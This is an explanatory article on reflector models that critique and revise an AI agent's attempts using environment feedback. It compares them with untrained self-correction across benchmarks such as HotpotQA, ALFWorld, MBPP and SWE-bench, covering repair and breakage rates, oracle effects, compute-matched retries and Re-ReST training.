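# Trained reflector models that correct an AI agent's work from environment feedback, compared with untrained self-correction

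## What is a reflector model, and how is its help measured?

A reflector is a language model trained to improve the work of another language model, the agent. After the agent attempts a task, the reflector reads the attempt, often together with outside feedback such as a failed test, and either rewrites it or writes advice for the next attempt. Papers also call the reflector a critic or a retrospective model, and the agent an actor, a generator or a coder. Untrained self-correction avoids the expense of training by prompting a model to criticise and revise its own work. A trained reflector is worth that expense only if it improves results more than prompting alone does. This difference is hard to measure because a second attempt can raise the score for reasons unrelated to the reflector.

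### Attempt, feedback, reflection, revision

*Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic language models as models that reason, act and interact. Such an agent might search Wikipedia, edit a file or move objects around a simulated kitchen, and each action returns an observation. A trajectory is the record of the agent's thoughts, actions and observations from one attempt. On a short programming task, the trajectory may be only the program.

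*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) includes one such task, which is to write a Python function, `check(n)`, that reports whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. In the three tests that come with it, the function must return False for 70, False for 23 and True for 73, since the reverse of 73 is 37 and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. Suppose the agent mistakenly subtracts 1 from n instead of from twice the reverse. For 73, the function compares 72 with 74 and returns False, so two tests pass and one fails. That result is environment feedback, meaning information about an attempt that comes from outside the models.

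The failed test shows that the function is wrong and on which input, but not which part of the line to change. The reflector has to work that out from the task, the faulty function and the test result. It might produce a corrected function, or a sentence of advice ("subtract the one from the doubled reverse, not from n") that is added to the agent's prompt for the next attempt. The tests then run again, and the loop ends when they pass or the agent runs out of attempts.

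*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gave this loop a form that many later papers build on. An actor produces a trajectory, an evaluator scores it, and a self-reflection model turns the trajectory and the score into a short written lesson. A memory, which usually holds one to three lessons, carries them into the next attempt. On long tasks, the hard part is finding the step that caused the failure. An agent may take thirty actions and receive a single failure signal at the end, even though one early mistake spoiled everything after it. Shinn and colleagues prompted an ordinary language model to find that step and trained nothing.

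The feedback can be misleading. In the example above, an incorrect function that returns True only for 73 would pass all three tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found false positive rates of 30 to 60% in earlier collections of competition problems, which had too few tests to stop wrong programs from passing. The rate fell to 4% in the paper's own collection, which added generated tests.

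### Design choices and training methods

Reflectors differ first in whether they rewrite the agent's attempt or give the agent advice. Researchers can check a rewritten attempt by running it, and can reuse it as training data if it passes, but the reflector must be able to do the task itself once it has the feedback. With advice, the agent still has to do the task, so researchers can judge the advice only by the agent's next attempt, and even good advice does not help an agent that cannot follow it.

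Reflector models also differ in when they run. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a reflector only while training the agent. The reflector rewrites failed attempts, and the successful rewrites go into the agent's training data. In deployment the agent works alone, so the reflector adds no model calls. A reflector that stays on in deployment adds at least one model call to every correction, and usually two.

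If a reflector stays in use after training, it matters a great deal whether it still sees environment feedback. A coding tool can often run tests, but a system answering a user's question has no reference answer to compare with, which is why Dou and colleagues leave their reflector out after training. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses test results to train a critic for code, then runs the critic without them. Two papers may therefore both report "gains from reflection" when one gives the reflector a correct verdict on every attempt and the other gives it none.

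Reflector models are trained with standard language-model methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs. For a rewriting reflector, the input is a task, a failed attempt and the feedback on it, and the target output is a successful attempt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one better and one worse, and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model.

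Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own outputs and makes high-reward outputs more likely, so it needs no examples to copy. For a reflector that advises an agent, the natural reward is the success of the agent's next attempt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward, scores each output by the difference between its actual and predicted reward, and limits how much each update can change the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples several outputs for the same input and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so a group whose outputs all succeed or all fail contributes nothing to training. Researchers often freeze the agent's weights while training the reflector, so that any change in the success rate comes from the reflector's side.

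### The benchmarks

Five sets of tasks recur in the experiments.

- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages; the usual feedback is whether the answer matches the reference exactly.
- ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as cooling a tomato in the fridge. Researchers commonly test on 134 environments of six task types, and the environment signals only whether the task is complete.
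- MBPP, the source of the `check` example, has 974 short Python problems at entry level with three tests each.
- CodeContests, the collection by Li and colleagues, has competition programming problems with a few public example tests and a larger hidden set that decides the result.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and a fix counts only if it resolves the issue without breaking what worked before, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains.

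Scores on SWE-bench Verified are not fully reliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that a strong model did not reliably solve, of which 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The frontier models in the study could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "flawed". These flaws affect a comparison of the same agent with and without a reflector less than they affect a ranking of models, though a test that rejects correct fixes will hide some real repairs.

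### Repairs and breakages

Coding papers mostly report pass@1, the share of problems that a single submitted answer solves, and the other benchmarks have similar success rates. A before-and-after difference in such a score hides two opposite flows. Revision makes some wrong attempts right and some right attempts wrong. Call the accuracy before revision a. The repair rate r is the share of wrong attempts that revision makes right, and the breakage rate b is the share of right attempts that it makes wrong. Of the attempts that were right, a(1 − b) stay right; of those that were wrong, (1 − a)r become right. So

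accuracy after one revision = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides self-correction in this way, calling 1 − b the "confidence level" and r the "critique score". Other papers use the terms correction and corruption, or recovery and harm. Some, including Xie and colleagues, report repairs and breakages as shares of all problems. Dividing the repairs by 1 − a and the breakages by a makes them comparable with the rates here.

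If a reviser fixes 15% of an agent's wrong answers (r = 0.15) and breaks 30% of its right ones (b = 0.30), an agent that solves 10 problems in 100 keeps 7 of them and gains an average of 13.5 from the 90 it got wrong, so its score rises from 10% to 20.5%. An agent that solves 60 keeps 42 and gains 6, so its score falls from 60% to 48%. The reviser's rates are the same in both cases, but the stronger agent has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

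Setting the gains (1 − a)r equal to the losses ab gives the break-even accuracy, r/(r + b), which is one third in this example. Revision helps below that accuracy and hurts above it. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that, for revision to help, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the breakage rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a reviser that breaks more than one in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

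Measured rates show the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often untrained self-correction repaired wrong answers and broke right ones across 29 open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) both repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers, while the larger broke only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger model's fell by 1.1, because they started at about 17% and 89% respectively. The tasks differ, so these results don't show which model revises better, but they do show that net gain is a poor measure of the quality of revision.

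### More than one round

If r and b stay constant from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + b), whatever its starting value. Each round multiplies the distance to that limit by 1 − r − b, which is 0.55 with the rates above.

| Revisions | Agent starting at 10% | Agent starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| Limit | 33.3% | 33.3% |

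Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and compared it with five rounds of self-correction on eight models and eight datasets. Rates from a single round closely predicted accuracy in later rounds. They call the limit an upper bound, which is correct for an agent that starts below it, but the 60% agent in the table starts above the limit and falls to it.

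The formula for one revision holds exactly for any set of paired results because it only counts them. The limit assumes that the rates stay the same from round to round. *MarkovScale* (2026), which models repeated revision with the same two states of right and wrong, describes this scheme as "a deliberate coarse-grained abstraction". There are reasons to expect the rates to change when a reflector is involved. Revision tends to fix the easy failures first, leaving harder ones for later rounds. Also, Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, with no environment feedback, whereas a loop like Reflexion keeps lessons from earlier attempts. For reflectors, the limit is therefore better used as a warning about which way accuracy may move than as a forecast of where it will end up.

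### What an oracle does to the sum

Oracle feedback is a correct verdict on each attempt, taken from the reference answer or from the real tests. If the loop stops at the first "right" verdict, it never revises a right answer, so b = 0. The formula becomes a + (1 − a)r, which cannot be lower than a, however bad the reflector is.

Reitich illustrates this with Huang and colleagues' published results for GPT-4 on 200 arithmetic problems. The model first got 191 right. After a round of revision without feedback, it had 183 right, so it must have broken at least 8 right answers. When an oracle kept it from revising right answers, it reached 195, so it must have repaired exactly 4 of the 9 wrong ones. If no right answers break (b = 0) and the repair rate is constant and above zero, accuracy approaches 100% with repeated revision. Yang and colleagues observed this when they gave models an oracle.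 On a yes-or-no question, the oracle reveals the answer, because a model that learns its "yes" was wrong can only switch to "no".

This protection depends on the verdict being accurate. If a test wrongly fails a correct program, the program goes back into the loop, where revision can break it. When the loop stops once a program passes public tests, but hidden tests decide the score, b can rise above zero again. When the same tests stop the loop and decide the score, b is zero by construction, but the agent has in effect submitted several answers. Shinn and colleagues note that a method that uses the real tests this way no longer qualifies for pass@1.

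### Separating the sources of gain

Extra attempts can raise a score without any reflection. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving each problem and retries all of them without looking at its first answers, it fixes 60% of its wrong answers and breaks 40% of its right ones, so accuracy stays at 60%. If an oracle tells the agent which answers are wrong and it retries only those, accuracy rises to 84%. Real problems vary in difficulty, and retries on the failed ones succeed less often than this, but some of the gain in any oracle-guided loop comes just from retrying and being told which answers are wrong.

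To isolate what training adds, an experiment has to replace the trained reflector with an untrained model and keep the agent, the feedback and the number of attempts the same. The agent must stay the same because the repair rate r and the break rate b depend on the task and on which reflector is paired with which agent. In Reitich's experiments on 500 arithmetic problems, Mistral repaired 263 answers and broke 10 when given worked solutions from Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 repaired 32 and broke 114 when given Mistral's solutions. Adding material from another model to the prompt can also do damage. On 357 MBPP programs that already passed their tests, revision broke 28 without such material and 100 with it.

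## How well does self-correction work without training?

In March 2023, two research groups reported large gains from prompting a language model to criticise and revise its own work without training. Much of the gain on reasoning tasks disappeared in later experiments that removed the reference answers guiding some of these revisions, or that compared revision with simply trying again. Models from 2025 and 2026 are less likely than those from 2023 to make an answer worse by revising it, but on mathematics, fresh attempts still work at least as well with the same amount of computation.

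### One model drafts, criticises and revises

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model with three prompts. The model writes a draft in response to the first. The second contains the task and the draft, and the model responds with feedback. The third adds that feedback, and the model uses it to try to improve the draft. The last two steps repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal, up to four times. Each revision prompt also includes the earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes.

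Madaan and colleagues ask a model for feedback on its own work that names a concrete change and where to make it. In one example, the model has written a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. Its feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result, and the next call returns a function that uses the formula. When they used generic feedback instead, the share of programs that ChatGPT sped up fell only from 27.5% to 26.0%, but its score for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2. With no feedback, the sentiment score was zero.

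Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4 gained most in dialogue, where evaluators preferred the revised reply 74.6% of the time and the first reply 25.4%. It gained least in school mathematics (GSM8K), where accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this small gain to the feedback step, because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain grew to more than 5 points, which shows that the models could fix some errors they could not find.

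### A written lesson from each failed attempt

In Reflexion, an agent attempts a task and, if it receives a signal that it failed, writes a lesson for its next attempt. In one ALFWorld task, Shinn and colleagues have the agent examine a mug by the light of a desk lamp. The agent sees the mug and a lamp on desk 1 and takes the mug, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. After the failure, the model is prompted to explain what went wrong. It writes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to go there first. This text is added to the prompt for the second attempt, in which the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug and turns on the lamp.

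On ALFWorld, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks, about 22 percentage points more than an agent that restarted on the same signals but wrote no reflections. Both agents could retry, so this comparison is good evidence that the reflections themselves helped.

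On HotpotQA, the loop compared each answer with the reference and let the agent retry only the questions it had got wrong. A GPT-4 agent that could search Wikipedia went from 39 to 51 correct answers out of 100. Retrying without written reflections, with some randomness in the sampling, fixed none of the failed questions. In a version of the task where the agent already had the relevant passages, written reflections gained 8 points more than showing the agent its last trajectory. These gains depend on oracle feedback, since the loop needs the reference answers to tell which questions to retry.

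For code, the model wrote its own tests, so the results still count as pass@1. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP. Programs that passed them were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop often stopped at a wrong program.

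Shinn and colleagues also tested the loop's parts separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with the full loop. Tests without written reflections left the score at 60%. Reflections without tests lowered it to 52%, because the agent could not tell when to stop and damaged programs that were already correct.

### What happens without the reference answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much of the reported gain from self-correction depended on oracle feedback. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again given the review. In one condition, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the reference answer. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had no outside information and had to decide for itself whether to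 keep its answer. Both conditions allowed at most two rounds.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | With oracle | No oracle, round 1 | No oracle, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
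| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rises when the oracle keeps right answers from being revised, but none rises without it, and after two rounds all six are lower than at the start. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two benchmarks and 100 on HotpotQA. But the GPT-3.5 results on the first two benchmarks use the full sets, which have more than 1,200 questions each.

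An oracle-guided gain may need little skill, as an example from CommonSenseQA shows. This is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, each with five options. Suppose that after a wrong answer a program guesses among the options it hasn't tried. It has a one in four chance of being right on the first retry and, if that fails, one in three on the second, so on average it fixes half of the wrong answers in two rounds. Guessing would raise GPT-3.5's initial 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached with oracle-guided self-correction.

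Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 fell to 38.1% on the same questions after one round, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K the model changed its answers less often, keeping the first one 74.7% of the time, but it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

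The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. Llama-2 scored 62.0% on GSM8K before revising its answers. After one round of revision, it scored 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems" and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. A third prompt that Huang and colleagues tried didn't improve accuracy either.

Huang and colleagues found a different fault in one of the Self-Refine tasks, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not make clear that all the concepts had to appear, but the feedback prompt had the model identify missing ones. In the original experiment, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%. The original gain therefore came largely from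 giving the model a requirement that the first prompt had left unclear.

### Where untrained self-correction does work

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the conflicting results on self-correction, separates three questions that papers had often treated as one: whether a model can improve its best first answer alone, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than what other methods produce with similar compute. Improving on a weak first draft doesn't answer the first two questions, and answering the third requires a comparison with those other methods.

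Their survey covers work up to May 2024 and comes to the following results.

| Source of the feedback | Does revision help? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement, on ordinary tasks | No reliable evidence that it does | Arithmetic, answering questions from memory |
| The model's own judgement, where checking is much easier than solving | Yes | Lists whose items the model can check one by one; making 24 from four given numbers |
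| Reliable outside tools | Yes | Running code, searching the web |
| Models fine-tuned to give feedback or revise | Yes, with large training sets | Several systems used over 100,000 examples |

The second row explains some early successes. A list of politicians born in New York is hard to write without mistakes, but the model can check each name with a separate question. It is also easy to check whether a sum comes to 24. On tasks like these, a model can check its own answers almost as well as an oracle could.

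For the third row, Kamoi and colleagues ask whether the first answer had the same help as the revision. If a system searches the web only when it revises, part of its gain may come from the search, which could have improved the first answer too. Running a program is fairer, because the model has to write the program before it can be run. By this standard, Reflexion's coding and ALFWorld experiments are fair, while its HotpotQA experiment depends on an oracle.

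The survey's main conclusion is that poor feedback is what limits self-correction. Models can usually revise well when they are reliably told what is wrong, but they are bad at finding the errors themselves. This is also the argument for a trained reflector. The survey cautions, however, that if researchers fine-tune any such corrector more heavily than the model that writes the first answer, an improvement over that answer doesn't show that correction was the best use of the training.

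### Does revising beat trying again?

Suppose that each independent try at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that a correct test stops the agent at its first success. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 30% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, regardless of earlier failures, it would solve 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of problems with up to three retries, without learning anything from its failures. If three rounds of reflection under the same test raise its success rate from 30% to 70%, reflection has done worse than retrying without reflection.

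If three revisions replace the three retries, and each repairs a failed attempt with probability r, the success rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)³. This beats four independent tries only if r is greater than p. If a revision needs two calls to the model, one for the criticism and one for the rewrite, it uses as many calls as two fresh tries. To do better than retrying, r must then exceed 1 − (1 − p)², which is 51% when p is 0.3.

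The 76% figure assumes that all problems are equally hard. If the agent has a 60% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance of solving the rest, its first-try score is still 30%, but four tries raise it only to 49%. The average success rate is not enough to calculate the effect of retries, so researchers have to run them on the real problems.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tests self-repair with Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model first writes several programs. If all fail the tests, it gets the error messages, explains each failure and writes repairs. The paper compares the pass rate with that of the same total number of fresh programs, so ten first programs with one repair each are compared with 20 fresh programs. Both methods use the full set of tests, so neither has an advantage from knowing which programs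 are correct.

Self-repair gave small gains on 300 problems from APPS, a collection that ranges from beginner exercises to programming competitions. GPT-4 beat fresh sampling by at most 8% in relative terms, and GPT-3.5 showed marginal gains only when it started from many programs. How the model divided its attempts between first programs and repairs mattered more than whether it repaired at all. GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of fresh sampling with ten first programs and one repair each, but 0.97 times with two first programs and ten repairs each. A varied set of first programs is more likely to include one that is close to a solution, whereas many repairs of one bad program tend to stay bad.

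Counting only programs makes repair look somewhat better than it is, because the explanations also use tokens. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by total tokens and found the same overall trends.

In a further experiment, only the source of the explanation changed. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 explained Code Llama's failures, and GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's, while the weaker model still wrote all the programs. In every pairing and at every budget, this worked better than either the weaker model's self-repair or fresh samples from it. The comparison doesn't account for the stronger model's higher price. The stronger model may also include part of the solution in its explanation, so the gain may not come only from better error-finding.

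Olausson and colleagues had 16 people explain 40 of GPT-4's failing programs, collecting two explanations for each program. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Of the repairs based on GPT-4's own explanations, 33.3% passed all tests, compared with 52.6% of those based on human explanations. On competition problems, the share rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. The participants sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the participants were not simply giving GPT-4 the answer.

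These experiments give a better reason to train a reflector than any of the headline gains from self-correction, because they keep the agent fixed and show that better advice makes its repairs succeed more often. They do not show whether training can produce advice of that quality.

When there is no test to stop the loop, self-correction is usually compared with self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common one. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. With nine GPT-3.5 responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

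### Do newer models correct themselves better?

The finding that revision without feedback lowers accuracy no longer holds as a general rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six benchmarks and found that self-correction raised accuracy on each when results were pooled across models. The largest gains were on SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy on SAT rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%.

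Their counts of repairs and breakages, converted here into shares of the wrong and right answers, reveal very different kinds of gain.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Repair rate | Breakage rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open-ended BBEH | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |
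| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |

BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, of which only the multiple-choice ones are used here. On SAT, Flash Lite repaired more than half of its wrong answers and broke almost none of its right ones. On HLE, DeepSeek broke nearly two thirds of its right answers but still gained 6.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which started at 81% on BBEH, broke very few right answers but didn't repair many wrong ones either.

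Within BBEH, revision helped more on subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Two other language models rated how easy the answers were to verify, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the result agrees with the survey's second row. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in the word game Codenames because it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns. Stav and colleagues compare revised answers only with first answers, so their results don't show that revision was worth the extra computation.

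Strong reasoning models may gain little from a second pass because they already correct errors while working out the first answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted errors into models' written reasoning on GSM8K. In 55 to 78% of cases, R1-family models still gave the right final answer without correcting the error in the text, and they explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The written reasoning is therefore a poor record of what the model has already corrected, which makes it harder for a person or another model to judge what still needs fixing.

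The errors that stronger models make may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. A stronger model may also have already solved the easier problems, so that its errors are mostly on hard ones. Either way, a strong model's low correction rate doesn't by itself show that it revises badly.

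The older objection, that self-correction uses too much compute, has held up better. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over sampled answers, using the same number of generated tokens for each comparison. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The prompting method was not reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and it was reliably worse in ten. Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored lower than voting in every setting.

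Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500. It scored 66.7%, the same as a single answer, but used 2,627 tokens per question instead of 543. Voting among separate attempts, using as many tokens as Self-Refine, scored 73.0%.

Reflexion without forced retries did surprisingly well on the smallest model, but only because the model judged itself correct on every question and never retried. The method therefore amounted to a single answer, which took little compute. Judgement improved with model size. When Mirzaei compared ways of choosing from the same eight sampled answers, taking the most common one beat letting the model choose by 5 to 17 points in the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points in the largest. Rewriting did not improve with size in this way, although these are all small models and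 larger ones might differ.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, reached a similar result with a method designed to make revision work as well as possible. It keeps revising a solution until the model reproduces it word for word. Further rounds would then change nothing, because the revision prompt stays the same and the model always picks its most likely next word. The method therefore uses the rest of its budget on a new solution. A vote over all the solutions gives the final answer. The experiments cover seven models, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B.

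In experiments by Bilal and colleagues, revision raised the accuracy of individual solutions by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Almost half of first revisions changed nothing, and after four rounds the answer rarely changed. With equal computation, their method, which combines revisions with fresh solutions, matched plain voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. Its advantage was speed, which is not evidence that revision finds better answers. On MATH-500, it reached the same 84.6% accuracy as voting with 41% of the sequential steps. With the revisions but not the fresh solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.5%.

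Test results still help with code, and they now help weaker models too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four attempts to repair a failed program, with the error message in the prompt each time. All seven improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. Even Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.1% to 76.8% on HumanEval. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave the wrong result, which require working out what the code should have done.

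Skill at repair explains only part of these gains, because the same tests were used to stop the loop and to score the code. The first prompt contained only the function's signature and description, so a failed test could reveal a detail of the task that the description had left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on HumanEval, but it had started low partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with the software that extracted its code. A second try could fix that extraction problem without the model writing better code.

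Arimbur also compared repair with independent resampling and found that repair becomes more advantageous as models get more capable. This result is more favourable to repair than the one Olausson and colleagues reported for 2023 models, but Arimbur's comparison isolates the effect of feedback less well because the two methods also sampled differently. The repairs used the model's most likely output each time, whereas independent samples need randomness to differ from one another.

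## What does a reflector gain by rewriting failed attempts into training data?

Huang and colleagues found that revising an answer without a correct verdict on whether it is right can lower accuracy. For this reason, Dou and colleagues' method, Re-ReST (Reflection-Reinforced Self-Training), uses a reflector only to repair failed attempts for the agent's training data, when researchers have the reference answers and tests. The reflector added 14 percentage points to the agent's success rate on ALFWorld but only about 2 on HotpotQA and MBPP. In their one comparison of a trained reflector with an untrained one, training the reflector improved the agent's score by less than a point.

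### From a failed attempt to a training example

Re-ReST builds on self-training, in which an agent attempts a set of tasks and is then fine-tuned on the attempts that pass a check for success. Self-training needs no examples from people or a stronger model, but tasks that the agent never solves add no training data. The reflector rewrites failed attempts so that some of those tasks can also be used for training.

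1. The agent attempts each training task three times.
2. The environment scores the attempts, and the successful ones go into the agent's training set.
3. The reflector reads each failed attempt, together with the task and the feedback, and produces one new attempt.
4. The environment scores the new attempts, and the successful ones also go into the training set.
5. Fine-tuning trains the agent on both kinds of success together.

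The agent and the reflector start from the same model but have separate weights. Each of the agent's training examples has only the task as input and a successful attempt as output. The failed attempt and the feedback are absent, so the agent learns to give the repaired answer on its first try.

Suppose the `check` function is one of the training problems and the agent writes three versions of it. The first correctly compares n with twice its reverse, minus 1. The second subtracts 1 from n instead, and the third forgets to subtract it at all. Both faulty versions return False for 73, where the test expects True. The correct version goes straight into the training set. The reflector receives each faulty version with its test results and writes a short diagnosis, followed by a new function. If the new function passes the tests, it becomes another training example for the same problem.

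In this case the reflector adds little, because the agent had already solved the problem once. It adds more when all three versions fail and self-training would have no example to learn from. But only the tests check the rewrites, so a wrong one that passes them, such as a function that returns True only for 73, enters the training set as a success.

The reflector can't edit a failed trajectory the way it edits a program, because a trajectory contains observations that have to come from the environment. For tasks with many steps, rewriting is therefore close to giving advice and trying again. On HotpotQA, the reflector starts the task again. One example in its prompt is a question about when the subject of the book *The Deliberate Stranger* was executed. In the failed attempt, the agent looks up the book, learns that it is about Ted Bundy, and answers "1989" without searching further. The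 reflection is that the agent should have searched for Bundy before answering. In the new attempt, it does so and finds the full date, January 24, 1989. On ALFWorld, the prompt for the new attempt includes a diagnosis, for instance that the agent kept picking up an alarm clock instead of turning on the desk lamp.

### How the reflector learns to repair

An untrained model can already act as the reflector, but Dou and colleagues fine-tune it first. Three attempts at the same task often include both a wrong one and a right one. Each such pair becomes a training example, with the right attempt as the target. The three versions of `check` give two pairs. An untrained copy of the reflector also tries to repair the failures, and its successes provide further examples. Fine-tuning then minimises the loss

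L = −E[log p(y_w | x, y_l)]

Here x is the task, y_l the wrong attempt, y_w the right one, and p the probability the reflector assigns to the right attempt. E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the reflector makes right attempts more likely. The formula omits the feedback, although the training examples include it.

When the agent fails a task three times, this way of collecting pairs has no correct attempt to use as a target. The reflector can then learn from the task only if its untrained copy happens to solve it, even though these are the tasks where a repair would help most.

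Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, had trained a separate corrector on similar pairs two years earlier. Their corrector stays in use after training and rewrites whatever the first model produces. For each problem they collect a pool of outputs and pair each output with others that score higher. They then sample the pairs for training with a probability proportional to

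exp(α × improvement in score + β × similarity of the two outputs)

so that the corrector mostly learns from large improvements that need small changes. The corrector's own rewrites join the pool for the next round. On a mixed set of arithmetic problems, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 62.4% when the pairs no longer had to be improvements. On GSM8K, it fell from 24.0% to 17.6% when the corrector's own rewrites stayed out of the pool.

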